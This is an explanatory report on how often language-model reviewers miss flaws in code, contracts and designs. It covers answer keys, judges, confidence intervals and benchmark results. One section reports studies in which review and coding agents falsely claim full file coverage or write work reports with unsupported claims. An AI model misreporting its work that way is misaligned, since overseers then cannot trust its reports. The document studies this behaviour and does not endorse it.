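# Miss rates and false reassurance when language models review code, contracts and designs

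## What a review can miss, and what a clean report does and does not say

AI review is the use of a large language model, a program that learns from text to produce text, to look for flaws in work made by people or other programs, such as a software change, a contract, an engineering specification or a technical paper. The practice is already routine in software. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) report in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that OpenAI's code reviewer was handling more than 100,000 code changes a day from outside the company as of October 2025. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, the announcement of a rival product, describes a system that runs on nearly every change the company's own engineers make.

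People who use such a review fix the problems it lists and worry less about everything else. Worrying less makes sense only if the reviewer finds most of the problems, and few users know what share it finds.

Here, a reviewer is a language model, or an agent built on one, that someone asks to find flaws. A person doing the same job is a human reviewer. The artifact is the thing under review. A flaw is a real defect in the artifact, such as a bug, a harmful clause or a design error. A finding is a problem the reviewer reports, whether or not it is real. A clean report is a review with no findings.

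### What goes in and what comes out

Programmers usually propose a change to software as a pull request, which contains the edited lines (the "diff"), a title and a description. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), a test of code reviewers, formally defines the input to a review as the pull request plus the state of the code before it, and the output as a set of pairs, each holding a comment in plain language and a proposed correction. Commercial tools work in much the same way. According to GitHub's *Application card* for its Copilot agents, the code reviewer combines the change with the title, the description and any instructions the team has written, and attaches its comments to particular lines.

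What a reviewer receives and returns depends on what is being reviewed. A contract reviewer typically gets the draft, perhaps with a list of terms the client will accept, and identifies clauses that are risky or missing. Shefa, Salado and colleagues (2026), in *Two Truths and A Lie?*, gave models sets of engineering requirements, including one for a robotic arm on the International Space Station, and asked whether each requirement met professional quality criteria. Mahmud (2026), in *RTLReviewBench*, supplied a specification and one module of chip-design code. The reviewer had to return a single verdict (correct, buggy or abstain) with its confidence and a short reason, whereas most code reviewers return a list of findings.

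The software that runs the review matters as much as the input. In the simplest arrangement, it sends the artifact to the model once and takes the reply as the review. The model can use only what that one message contains, so if a changed function breaks something in a file outside the diff, the evidence is missing. An agent works in a loop instead. The model can open a file, search the code or run a test, and it uses each result to choose its next action until it writes its report. When Trębacz and colleagues gave a GPT-5 model access to the whole repository and let it run code, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms.

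*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) introduces CRBugBench, a benchmark of real code changes that each contain a bug which people later confirmed. The agents reviewing these changes could run code, but did not know that a bug was there. They spent 75% of their turns reading and searching, and 8% running code. Six leading models opened the faulty file in 95.6% of runs, reported something about that file in 80.2%, and identified the actual bug in 56.2%. In about nine in ten of the misses, the agent had opened the faulty file.

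Some products add further stages. Anthropic's *Code Review* describes a service in which several agents search in parallel for different classes of problem, a verification step discards the findings it judges to be false, and the system ranks the rest by severity. The verification step reduces false alarms, but it can also discard a real flaw, and the user does not see the discarded findings.

### Ten flaws, eight findings

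Suppose a change to a billing program contains ten flaws, and a reviewer returns eight findings. Seven each identify a different real flaw, and the eighth describes a problem that does not exist.

If an artifact contains ten flaws and a reviewer reports eight findings, seven of them may be real flaws and the eighth a false alarm. The detection rate, also called recall or sensitivity, is the share of the flaws that the reviewer reports, here seven out of ten, or 70%. The miss rate is the remaining 30%. Precision is the share of findings that are real, here seven out of eight, or 87.5%. The denominator for precision is the number of findings, which anyone with the report can count, but the denominator for the detection rate is the number of flaws, which is known only to someone with an answer key, a list of the flaws the artifact actually contains.

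A reviewer's reporting threshold is how sure it must be that a problem is real before reporting it. The invented figures below show how the results in the billing example change when that threshold moves, and when a more able reviewer takes over.

| Reviewer | Findings | Real | False alarms | Detection rate | Miss rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8 | 7 | 1 | 70% | 30% | 87.5% |
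| Same reviewer, higher threshold | 4 | 4 | 0 | 40% | 60% | 100% |
| Same reviewer, lower threshold | 15 | 9 | 6 | 90% | 10% | 60% |
| More able reviewer | 10 | 9 | 1 | 90% | 10% | 90% |

With a higher threshold, the report looks flawless because every finding is correct, but the reviewer misses six of the ten flaws. With a lower threshold, the reviewer catches two more flaws but also raises five more false alarms. Only the more able reviewer both catches more flaws and raises fewer false alarms than the original.

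Teams that build review tools deliberately choose how readily the tool reports problems. Trębacz and colleagues gave their reviewer guidelines that ranged from reporting only severe problems the model was sure of to reporting as much as it could find. They found the expected tradeoff between precision and recall, and a newer model with better tools improved both. For the shipped product, they accepted a slightly lower detection rate in exchange for fewer false alarms because they believed developers stop using a noisy tool.

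Their rule for what is worth reporting also gives a confidence threshold. Let p be the probability that a finding is correct, S the time it saves if it is, V the time a person needs to verify it, and F the damage a false alarm does, measured in time. The expected value of reporting is p × S − V − (1 − p) × F, which is positive when p is greater than (V + F) / (S + F). If V is five minutes and F is ten, a finding that would save 140 minutes is worth reporting at anything above 10% confidence. One that would save 20 minutes needs more than 50%, and one that would save five is never worth reporting, even when the reviewer is certain. A reviewer that follows this rule will sensibly leave out some small flaws it has noticed, so a reader who doesn't know the rule can't tell whether a clean report means that the reviewer found no flaws or only that it found none worth reporting.

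Results from hardware review separate a model's threshold for rejecting a module from its ability to tell faulty modules from correct ones. Mahmud tested 12 models on 114 faulty modules and 114 correct ones. Gemini 3.8 Flash accepted none of the faulty modules but rejected 15 of the correct ones. Claude Haiku 5.5, with extended thinking on, accepted three faulty modules and rejected two correct ones. A difference in threshold could account for these results, since each model does better on one kind of error. It cannot account for the gap between Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-4.1 mini, which also accepted three faulty modules but rejected 61 correct ones. Claude Haiku 5.5 is far better at telling the two kinds of module apart.

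Reviewers also differ in which kind of error they make more often. Mahmud's models as a group rejected correct work more than five times as often as they passed faulty work. Shefa and colleagues found the reverse for engineering requirements, where the best Anthropic model detected a median of 47% of the problems that experts had identified and wrongly flagged 11% of the sound items. An impression that models are too cautious or too lax with one kind of artifact is therefore unreliable for another.

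### Three forms of false reassurance

A review gives false reassurance when it makes people more confident in an artifact than the reviewer's actual detection rate justifies. The reassurance can come from a clean report, a list of findings, or a statement about the work done.

A review can report no problems in a flawed artifact. Mahmud's 12 models together declared 59 faulty modules correct, about 4% of the faulty modules they reviewed. *The End of Code Review* (2026), which argues for replacing human inspection with agents, acknowledges that a human reviewer who is unsure will typically say so, while a model may silently approve. A review may produce no findings because the artifact is sound, because suspected problems fell below the reporting threshold, because the search was shallow, or because the review never finished. In Anthropic's service, a run that times out or hits an error posts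 no findings and does not block the change. The title of the status entry records the failure, but a developer who looks only for comments can't tell the failed run from a clean report.

Readers can mistake a partial list of problems for a full one. In the billing example, a developer who fixes all seven real problems listed in the review still ships three flaws. This is easy to overlook because seven good catches look like the result of a thorough search. Many lists are also partial by design. Anthropic's documentation suggests instructions that cap minor findings at five per review and skip generated files. The standard prompt in CRBugBench encouraged agents to report only important findings.

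Readers who stop early in a list of findings can also miss bugs. On bugs that human reviewers had caught before the change was merged, Yang and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5's first finding identified the bug in 48.3% of tasks, one of its first five did in 79.6%, and one of its first ten did in 86.0%. GitHub warns that its reviewer may not identify every problem, especially in large or complex changes. That is true of any reviewer, and without a miss rate, readers can't use the warning to decide how much more checking to do.

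**A reviewer can claim to have checked something it did not check.** In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents to review sets of files and compared the final reports with the record of what each agent had opened. A single distinctive line was enough for a file to count as opened, yet agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. Of those incomplete runs, 52.8% ended with an explicit false claim of full coverage, and another 27.5% did not mention the gap. The scenarios were designed to require long and thorough reading, so these rates will not hold for every small review.

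The problem extends beyond review to the reports that coding agents write about their own work. For *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026), a different group from the makers of CRBugBench, sampled 435 of these reports from real development sessions. They found that 37.24% contained at least one claim that was false or that the agent's records did not support.

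Accurately reporting what was read would remove this last form of false reassurance but not the other two. In the file-review experiment, agents reported planted flaws 83.2% of the time when they had read all the relevant lines, and 1.8% of the time when they had not. So agents almost always had to read the relevant lines to find a flaw, but they sometimes missed it even then. Runs that touched every file still missed 32.4% of the planted flaws, though touching a file did not mean reading all of it. Runs that admitted a gap missed 76.8%, more than any other group, but they had warned their readers, so a reviewer's miss rate does not measure how badly it misled someone.

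### Why false alarms are visible and misses are not

A person can judge each finding that a model reports. A developer will usually reject a comment about a bug that does not exist, and software can count the rejections. Anthropic attaches thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons to every finding and uses the totals to tune its reviewer. Users can't rate a missed flaw this way because it produces no comment.

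Vendors can more easily publish figures on the comments a reviewer makes than on the flaws it misses. Anthropic's announcement reports that engineers mark less than 1% of findings as incorrect and that 84% of large changes receive findings, but it gives no miss rate. Trębacz and colleagues report that authors change their code in response to 52.7% of comments and that over 80% of reactions are positive. These figures don't measure missed flaws, and they are imperfect even as measures of precision, because people often ignore a bad comment without marking it and may skip a correct one that seems trivial. The OpenAI team does report one sign that fewer flaws are missed, which is that fewer merged changes later needed a bug fix. It also warns against treating a clean review as a guarantee of safety.

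A reviewer can make mostly useful comments and still miss most defects. Pereira and colleagues ran the commercial reviewer Gemini Code Assist on 174 code changes, each with one known defect. Judges rated 78.0% of its comments useful, but it identified only 8.1% of the known defects. "Useful" is looser than "correct" here, since it includes suggestions about style and performance, and the changes may have held other defects that nobody had labelled. Still, a team that saw only the comments would have thought the tool worthwhile and could not have known that it had missed about eleven in twelve of the known defects.

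When recall is measured from ordinary use, it can rise as people review less carefully. OpenHands' *The Verification Stack* (2026), from a company that makes coding agents, defines its review bot's recall as the share of all adopted suggestions that came from the bot. In the billing example, if a human reviewer notices one of the three missed flaws and the developer fixes all eight that were found, the bot scores seven out of eight, or 87.5%. If the human reviewer trusts the bot and adds nothing, the score rises to 100%. The true detection rate is 70% in both cases. OpenHands also counts a review with no suggestions as perfectly precise, so a clean report on a flawed change can only help the bot's precision score.

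Radiologists have faced the problem of unnoticed misses for much longer. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (Wolfe, 2016) notes that a missed case may "walk out of the clinic" without the researcher ever learning of the error. In software or contract work, a miss comes to light only as an escape, a flaw that someone finds after it has passed review, perhaps after it has done damage. Often no one traces it back to the review. To detect misses sooner, someone must give the reviewer artifacts whose flaws are already known, or insert flaws on purpose.

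Wolfe also describes two effects in human searchers. People who have found one target are more likely to miss the next, which radiologists call satisfaction of search, and people miss rare targets more often than common ones. If either effect also occurs in language models, a detection rate from a test in which every artifact contains exactly one flaw may not carry over to everyday work.

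## Measuring the miss rate against known flaws, with code review as the worked case

A test against known flaws has five steps:

1. Build an answer key that describes each flaw and its location.
2. Give the reviewer the artifact without revealing that it contains a flaw.
3. Decide which findings, if any, match the flaws in the key.
4. Run the same reviewer on clean copies to count false alarms.
5. Report the detection rate with an interval that reflects how many flaws the test contained.

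Code is the easiest artifact to test this way, because software projects keep a dated record of every change, the comments on it and the later repairs.

### Where the answer key comes from

Test builders have taken known flaws from four sources: comments by human reviewers, bugs people found after merging a change into the main code, flaws inserted on purpose, and the pooled findings of several models. Each source biases the measured detection rate differently.

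Most human review comments don't describe bugs. When Yang and colleagues built CRBugBench, they sampled 8,639 discussion threads that had already passed automatic quality filters. A model then removed remarks about style, naming, tests and minor preferences, along with concerns that the discussion had resolved, which left 865 bugs. A tester who skips this filtering will record a miss whenever the model being tested doesn't repeat a human's comment about a variable name.

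Human comments are also incomplete. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *AACR-Bench*, began with 391 issues that people had raised on 200 code changes. They then had six models review the same changes and 80 engineers check the results. This added 1,114 issues, so the human comments covered about a quarter of the final list. In a test based only on those comments, correct findings about the other three quarters would have counted as false alarms.

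Bugs discovered after merging mattered enough for someone to report and repair them. To use one in a test, whoever builds the test must find the change that introduced it. The usual method, SZZ, finds the earlier change that last touched the lines the repair altered or deleted. That change may only have moved or reformatted a line that was already faulty. Yang and colleagues had a model check 1,168 of these links between repairs and earlier changes, and it rejected 37%. SZZ also works poorly for omissions, because a repair that only adds a forgotten check alters no existing lines to trace.

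Further filtering can leave such a key with flaws that are easier to catch than those in real work. Pereira and colleagues used a model to discard bugs that it classified as not preventable by more careful review. They then dropped any bug they could not trace to a single change, leaving 584 of 2,294 candidates. The researchers acknowledge that the model may have discarded bugs that a human reviewer could catch.

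A tester who plants flaws knows what and where they are and can choose how many to include, but simple seeded flaws are easier to find than real ones. Mahmud compared the two kinds on the same 42 chip designs, using 12 models. The models missed 9 of 504 seeded faults (1.8%) and 28 of 504 real ones (5.6%). Each seeded fault changed a single operator. The real faults were mistakes by code-writing models, and Mahmud suggests that they were harder to spot because the surrounding code looked plausible. A test with only the seeded faults would have understated the miss rate by a factor of about three.

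Pooling the findings of several models fills gaps in the human comments, but the resulting answer key still omits every flaw that no contributor found. Suppose a set of changes contains 100 flaws and the contributing models together find 60. A model that found 40 of them scores 67% (40 of 60), although its true detection rate is 40%. The key also puts models that didn't contribute to it at a disadvantage. If a new model finds 45 flaws, ten of them missing from the key, it scores 58% (35 of 60), and the other ten count as false alarms until someone adds them. Both problems apply to AACR-Bench, because all five models that Zhang and colleagues tested had helped to build the key, and models supplied about three quarters of its entries.

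A wrong entry in the key, by contrast, inflates the miss rate, because a good reviewer will correctly not report it. Mahmud found that in six of the original 120 designs, the supposedly faulty module was sound and failed its test only because of quirks in the simulator. Those six designs had produced half of all the recorded misses. In the corrected set, all 12 models failed on only one module, and its specification turned out to conflict with the reference answer. Before publishing a miss rate, a tester should therefore recheck the flaws that nearly every reviewer missed.

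### Hiding the flaw and adding clean copies

The reviewer should get the same request it would get in ordinary work. CRBugBench's agents saw the change, its title and description, and the repository as it stood at the time. The builders deleted all later history, because the eventual fix would have revealed the bug, and restricted internet access. They searched the agents' logs for signs of cheating and found none. Mahmud removed file names and code comments that hinted at the answer.

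Deleting the code's history doesn't help if the fix was in the model's training data. Pereira and colleagues drew their bugs from well-known public projects and warn that this may have raised the detection rates they measured. A team that tests on its own private code largely avoids the problem.

A test with only flawed artifacts can't distinguish a capable reviewer from one that objects to everything. In Mahmud's test, GPT-4.1 caught 98.2% of faulty modules but also rejected 58.8% of the correct ones. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) describes the same tendency in ordinary software, where models often concluded that correct programs failed to meet their requirements. More elaborate prompts could make this worse.

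The most convenient clean copy is the repaired version of the flawed artifact. It also helps to identify lucky hits, because a reviewer that reports the same bug after the repair may have been guessing on the original. The reviewer should see only one version at a time, because Mahmud found that most models pick out the correct module more reliably when shown both, and in real work there is no correct version to compare with.

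A "clean" label is more reliable for a small module than for a large change. A chip module that passes a thorough simulation is probably sound. In *SWR-Bench*, Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2025) classified whole pull requests, and counted one as clean if a model found no request for a correction in its review history. They also traced later bug fixes back to their sources to catch problems that the human reviewers had missed. Some of these changes may still contain flaws that nobody has noticed, and if a reviewer finds one, the finding will be counted as a false alarm.

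CRBugBench has no clean copies. It measures how many known bugs an agent reports, and gives no false-alarm rate to set beside that figure.

### Matching findings to flaws

A reviewer can reject a faulty artifact for the wrong reason. Mahmud's test counts any "buggy" verdict on a faulty module as correct, so Mahmud separately checked whether the explanations named the fault. Most did, but Llama 3.3 70B called 74% of the faulty modules buggy and correctly explained the fault in only 41%. Its miss rate is 26% if only the verdict counts and 59% if the explanation must also be correct.

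When a reviewer returns a list, someone has to compare each finding with the description of the known flaw. Counting shared words works badly because two people can describe the same bug in different terms. In *From Static to Dynamic*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared several automatic methods with the decisions of four senior developers. They measured agreement with a weighted kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Two standard measures of word overlap scored 0.21 and 0.27. The best model judge, which answered yes or no for each known defect, scored 0.73.

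CRBugBench takes the majority vote of three judges from different companies (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Flash), which limits the effect of any bias a judge has towards models from its own family. On 40 reviews that people also scored, the panel's agreement with the human scores had a kappa of 0.89. Pereira and colleagues gave their judges and human experts the harder task of sorting comments into hits, other valid suggestions and noise. One judge matched the majority of three experts on 71.7% of 60 comments, and the experts often disagreed with each other.

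The three model judges agreed on which systems did better but not on their detection rates. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the judges, gave the lowest rate for eight of the nine systems. It is therefore fairly safe to compare two reviewers scored by the same judge, but a gap of a few points between benchmarks with different judges may come only from the difference in judges.

Long reports also give a judge more chances to wrongly credit the reviewer. If a judge wrongly accepts 2% of unrelated findings, and its errors are independent, a report with ten findings that misses the bug has an 18% chance of getting credit for it. When an artifact contains several flaws, the judge might also credit a single vague comment with finding more than one. *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) prevents this by letting each finding match at most one flaw.

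### Putting an interval on 36 out of 50

Suppose a team tests its reviewer on 50 known bugs and the reviewer finds 36. The observed detection rate is 72% and the miss rate is 28%, but another 50 bugs of the same kind would probably have given a somewhat different result. A Wilson interval gives the range of true detection rates reasonably compatible with this result. Let p be the observed detection rate, n the number of bugs, and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence.

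Center = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n) = (0.72 + 0.0384) / 1.0768 = 0.704

Half-width = z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) / (1 + z²/n) = 1.96 × √(0.004032 + 0.000384) / 1.0768 = 0.121

The detection rate is therefore between 58.3% and 82.5%, and the miss rate between 17.5% and 41.7%. If the reviewer had found 360 of 500 bugs, the detection rate would still be 72%, but the interval would narrow to between 67.9% and 75.8%.

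A perfect score also needs an interval. A reviewer that finds all 50 bugs could still have a true miss rate of up to 7.1%. Gemini 3.8 Flash missed none of Mahmud's 114 faulty modules, so its true miss rate could be as high as 3.3%.

The formula assumes that each bug is a separate trial. If several bugs are in the same change, the reviewer may find or miss them together, so the true uncertainty is larger than the formula gives. The usual remedy is to resample whole changes many times and measure how much the detection rate varies. Pereira and colleagues calculate their intervals this way.

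To compare two reviewers, a team should run both on the same bugs and look at the ones that only one of them caught. Suppose a second reviewer finds 41 of the 50 bugs, including seven that the first missed, but misses two that the first caught. If the reviewers were equally good, nine disagreements would still split at least as unevenly as seven to two about 18% of the time, so the ten-point improvement is weak evidence that the second reviewer is better.

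None of these calculations corrects for a biased answer key or a lenient judge. They also apply only to bugs like those in the test.

### How many real bugs agents catch

CRBugBench applies most of this procedure on a large scale. Its public part has 1,000 code changes, each with one known bug, from 98 established open-source projects in five programming languages. Human reviewers caught half of the bugs before merging, and the other half were reported afterwards. The median change adds or removes 189 lines in total. Another 800 changes come from two very large private repositories at one company.

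Each agent ranks its own findings by severity. Yang and colleagues count a bug as caught if any of the top five findings identifies it, on the grounds that developers have limited attention. The table below gives results for six of the ten models on the public changes. The last three columns average the two halves.

| Model | Caught, bugs found before merging | Caught, bugs found after merging | Caught in top five, average | Caught by first finding, average | Findings per review |
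|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% | 71.9% | 42.3% | 6.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.0% | 46.6% | 58.3% | 38.8% | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% | 57.3% | 36.6% | 3.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 63.9% | 47.8% | 55.9% | 36.8% | 3.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1% | 36.4% | 47.7% | 36.2% | 2.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43.0% | 23.0% | 33.0% | 25.3% | 2.9 |

Every model did worse on the bugs that people had found only after merging, as one would expect if bugs that escape human review are also harder for models. A test built only from human comments will therefore probably overstate how well a reviewer catches the bugs people overlook.

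The best average rose from 47.7% to 71.9% in the five months between the releases of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 5. Part of the gain seems to come from longer reports. Opus 5 returned nearly three times as many findings as Opus 4.6, and if only the first finding counts, its lead shrinks from 24 points to six. A prompt that asked for fuller lists also raised the top-five scores of several other models. The extra findings included real bugs, but without clean copies of the code or a check on the remaining findings, there is no way to know how many false alarms came with them.

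Errors in the key also affect these numbers. The team checked a random sample of 40 bugs and judged that 37 were real defects that a reviewer could have found from the available material. If the same share of all the bugs is valid, and Opus 5 missed all the invalid ones, its detection rate on valid bugs would be 71.9 / 92.5, or about 78%. The 95% interval for the valid share runs from 80.1% to 97.4%, so the correction could be much larger or smaller.

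When Yang and colleagues ran four of the strongest models on the private repositories, performance fell by up to 25.5%. Those repositories average more than 100,000 source files, compared with about 3,000 in the public projects. Fewer of the private bugs were visible in the changed lines (22.8%, against 46.1% in public code), but that difference explains only a fifth of the drop. They suspect that much of the rest arose because the private code requires specialized knowledge that the models could not have learned in training. Familiarity with the public projects might also have helped the models there. Two repositories from one company are too little evidence to be sure, and Yang and colleagues recommend that teams use the same method to build a test from their own history.

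An old model's results can't be assumed to hold for a new one, even when the average improves. In some comparisons, as many as 8.9% of the bugs were ones that the weaker model caught and the better model missed. For moves to Opus 5, that share was at most 1.2%. In Mahmud's test, a newer model, Claude Haiku 5.5, missed only 3.5% of faulty modules even without extended thinking. But a reviewer in that test judges one module against its specification, so the low miss rate is weak evidence of how the model would do on a large repository.

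### What makes a bug harder to catch

Yang and colleagues used a regression to estimate how each feature of the change and the bug relates to detection, holding the other measured features constant. The results are odds ratios. The odds of detection are the chance of catching a bug divided by the chance of missing it, so a 60% detection rate means odds of 1.5. An odds ratio of 0.5 halves those odds to 0.75, or a detection rate of 43%. The last column below shows the detection rate after applying each ratio to a bug that the agent would otherwise catch 60% of the time.

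| Feature | Odds ratio | Detection rate, starting from 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Larger change (one standard deviation, on a log scale) | 0.591 | 47% |
| Change is a bug fix, compared with a new feature | 0.521 | 44% |
| Bug is visible in the changed lines | 2.621 | 80% |
| Bug is of high severity | 1.906 | 74% |
| Bug affects usability, compared with basic function | 0.454 | 41% |

Changes that mixed several kinds of file, such as source code, tests and configuration, were also harder to review. Programming language made no clear difference, and neither did repository size once the analysis accounted for the size of the change.

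The result for bug fixes is less obvious than the others. The researchers attribute it to agents concentrating on whether a fix works and paying less attention to what else it might break. Nobody has tested this directly, and the regression shows only associations. Even so, the figures are good reason to report separate miss rates for large changes and for bugs that depend on code outside the diff, because an average from small, self-contained changes would understate both.

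### Where the misses arise

Out of every 1,000 runs by the six leading models, 438 missed the bug. The logs show that in 44 of these the agent never opened the faulty file, in 154 it opened the file but reported nothing about it, and in 240, more than half, it commented on the file without identifying the bug. Even a perfect tool for locating the right file would address only about a tenth of the misses.

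Claude Opus 5 reported something about the faulty file in 91.9% of runs and identified the bug in 75%, so about two thirds of its misses came in runs where it had commented on the right file. Those comments may have concerned unrelated problems, so these misses include cases where the agent misunderstood the faulty code and cases where it never considered that code.

Yang and colleagues read 20 tasks on which the agents' results differed. In many failures, the agent needed knowledge that the change did not contain, such as how the rest of the repository behaved or what an external library did. In others, the agent accepted what the author had written. One change to Selenium, a tool for automating web browsers, had a faulty condition, but a code comment and the description both stated the intended behavior, and every model accepted the condition as correct. In a change to the search engine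 Elasticsearch, Opus 5 assumed the faulty line was correct and checked the rest of the file against it.

Running the code sometimes revealed bugs that reading it had not. Opus 5 caught one bug in the video downloader yt-dlp by retrieving about 25 archived web pages and running the new code, which worked on only two of the nine pages Opus 5 tested.

Zheng and colleagues found similar causes in their benchmark, MCR-Bench, where four programmers classified the misses. About 23% involved effects across files, and another 22% required reasoning about what the code was supposed to do. In 15%, the model treated a partial repair as a complete one, and in 6.5% it accepted the developer's account without checking the code. In a quarter, the model failed to keep track of a problem from an earlier round of review. This cause is specific to MCR-Bench, which follows a change through several rounds.

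### Why other benchmarks give such different rates

In Kumar's SWE-PRBench, from March 2026, none of the eight models detected more than 31% of the problems that human reviewers had flagged. The gap between that result and 79.6% for Claude Opus 5 is hard to explain without looking at what each test required.

SWE-PRBench scores models against the substantive comments human reviewers made, whether or not those comments were about bugs. Each model received the diff and a summary in a single prompt of about 2,000 tokens (a token is roughly a short word or part of one), and could not open files or run code. The instructions asked for four to six issues. Since each finding can match only one human comment, a model that returns five findings on a change with ten comments can't score above 50%, however good they are. All eight models scored lower overall when the prompt included more context, which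 Kumar attributes to difficulty focusing on the changed lines.

MCR-Bench reports much higher detection rates, 63.0% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 56.1% for GPT-5.2. The review discussion so far, which the models also see, is a likelier reason for the high scores than the mix of defects. It may already describe any defect that a human raised in an earlier round, so part of the task is to read and remember. About two thirds of the known defects in the 2,269 tasks concern maintainability, such as naming, comments and code structure, but models on average did slightly better on functional defects. The builders also kept only tasks on which three runs of their annotation model fully agreed, which may have removed ambiguous cases.

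Two models took several of these tests, which makes it possible to hold the model fixed while the test changes.

| Test and method | Source of the answer key | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-PRBench, one short prompt | Human comments | 30.6% | – |
| CRBugBench, before merging | Human comments, bugs only | 43.0% | – |
| CRBugBench, after merging | Later bug reports | 23.0% | – |
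| CR-Bench-v2, with self-critique | Later bug reports | – | 33.0% |
| MCR-Bench, direct prompt | Human comments | 63.0% | 56.1% |
| MCR-Bench, through the tool PR-Agent | Human comments | 26.9% | 34.0% |
| AACR-Bench, direct prompt | Pooled findings | – | 47.1% |
| AACR-Bench, through the agent Claude Code | Pooled findings | – | 3.0% |

Claude Haiku 4.5's scores range from 23.0% to 63.0% with no change to the model. On problems that humans caught before merging, it scored 30.6% in SWE-PRBench and 43.0% in CRBugBench. Replacing it with Claude Opus 5 in CRBugBench adds another 37 points. So the better model accounts for roughly three quarters of the 49-point gap between Haiku 4.5 in SWE-PRBench and Opus 5 in CRBugBench. The answer key, prompt, tools and judging together account for the rest. This split is approximate because nobody has run Opus 5 under SWE-PRBench's conditions for this comparison,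 and its advantage might be smaller there.

The software around the model can affect the detection rate as much as the answer key does. In AACR-Bench, GPT-5.2's detection rate fell from 47.1% to 3.0% when it worked through Claude Code, and it wrote about 1/22 as many comments. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate fell from 42.9% to 10.1% with the same agent, but its precision rose from 8.7% to 39.9%, as one would expect from a much higher reporting threshold. GPT-5.2's precision barely improved, so the agent mostly suppressed that model's useful findings along with the rest. A published detection rate therefore applies to a particular combination of model, prompt and tools, and a team that changes any of them needs to measure again.

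The most extreme result comes from *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026), which studied changes to the plain-language instruction files that tell coding agents how to behave in a repository. Three widely used agents, each with the full repository available, recovered between 1.3% and 3.9% of the 1,962 concerns that people had raised and checked. One of the agents ran on GPT-5.5, which had caught 63.3% of the bugs that people found before merging in CRBugBench.

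The scoring was strict, counting a concern as caught only if a human judge could quote a passage from the review that raised it. The agents also had no web access, which would have made some factual errors hard to confirm. But many of the concerns were about whether an instruction was true, necessary or out of date, which a compiler or test suite can't check. A reviewer's detection rate on code is a poor guide to its detection rate on rules written in prose, even in the same repository.

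## Miss rates in contracts, designs and technical documents

Developers can often confirm a suspected bug by running the program. Reviewers can't test a contract this way, and engineers can't test a set of requirements until someone has built the system. A person has to decide what counts as a flaw, which depends on whose interests the document should protect or what the design is supposed to do.

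Many flaws in these documents are also omissions. *Better Call CLAUSE* (Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli et al., 2025) cites *Perini Corp. v. Greate Bay Hotel & Casino*, a dispute over a building contract with no waiver of consequential damages (indirect losses such as lost profits). The omission left the construction manager liable for $14.5 million, more than 20 times the contract's fee, but it worked in the casino's favor. A reviewer that doesn't know which side it is working for can't tell whether to report such a gap.

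Design review has a similar problem with requirements. Mahmud found that one recurring reason models rejected correct chip modules was that they added requirements about timing, reset style or coding conventions that were not in the specification. An answer key therefore has to specify the client for a contract or the requirements for a design, and list what should be present as well as what is wrong.

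### Finding named clauses in a contract

*ContractEval* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 102 commercial contracts, using 4,128 questions about 41 types of clause, such as license grants and renewal terms. Specially trained law students, supervised by experienced lawyers, had marked the relevant passages. For each question, the model had to quote the passage that answered it or reply "no related clause."

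GPT-4.1 wrongly reported no clause 7.1% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 1.1% and Qwen3 8B 24.8%. These rates must be shares of the roughly 1,240 questions that had a clause to find, which were about 30% of all the questions. If they were shares of all the questions, a model would have to miss every clause to score about 30%, but a compressed version of Qwen3 8B scored 30.6% even though it found many clauses. GPT-4.1 therefore made this error about 88 times, not the 293 times that 7.1% of all the questions would give.

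A model can also miss a clause by quoting the wrong passage or only part of the right one. The full detection rate can be calculated from the paper's F1 and F2 scores. Both combine precision (P) with the detection rate (R), and F2 gives R more weight.

F1 = 2PR / (P + R) and F2 = 5PR / (4P + R), so R = 3 / (5/F2 − 2/F1)

For GPT-4.1, F1 is 0.641 and F2 is 0.672, so recall is R = 3 / (7.44 − 3.12) = 0.69, and the miss rate is 31%. The same scores also give the precision, which can be used to calculate how often the model quoted a clause for questions that had none.

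| Model | Wrongly replied "no related clause" | Miss rate, all causes | Quoted a clause where there was none |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.1% | 31% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.1% | 29% | 49% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.5% | 38% | 32% |
| Qwen3 8B | 24.8% | 59% | 6% |

In the second column, an answer counts only if it covers the whole marked passage. A lawyer who is shown half of the right clause will probably read the rest, so GPT-4.1's practical miss rate is between 7% and 31%.

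The last column matters most to a lawyer checking whether a contract lacks a protection. If the model quotes a passage for a clause that isn't in the contract, the lawyer can miss the gap, although reading the quotation gives them a chance to notice that it is irrelevant. Gemini 2.5 Pro almost never overlooks a clause completely, but it quotes a passage for about half of the clauses that don't exist. Qwen3 8B makes the opposite error, overlooking clauses that are in the contract.

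These rates come from an easier task than open-ended review, because every question names the clause to look for. The models are from 2025 and did worse on rare or long clauses.

### Altered contracts and comparisons with lawyers

To test for flaws directly, Roy Choudhury and colleagues used a model to alter more than 7,500 contracts in ten ways. The alterations cover five categories: ambiguity, omission, misused terms, broken structure and inconsistency. Each category has one version that conflicts with the rest of the contract and one that conflicts with the law. A second automated step discarded weak alterations. Three language-processing specialists then checked a quarter of the data and accepted 98.58% of that quarter, but only one legal expert took part, to confirm that the categories were realistic.

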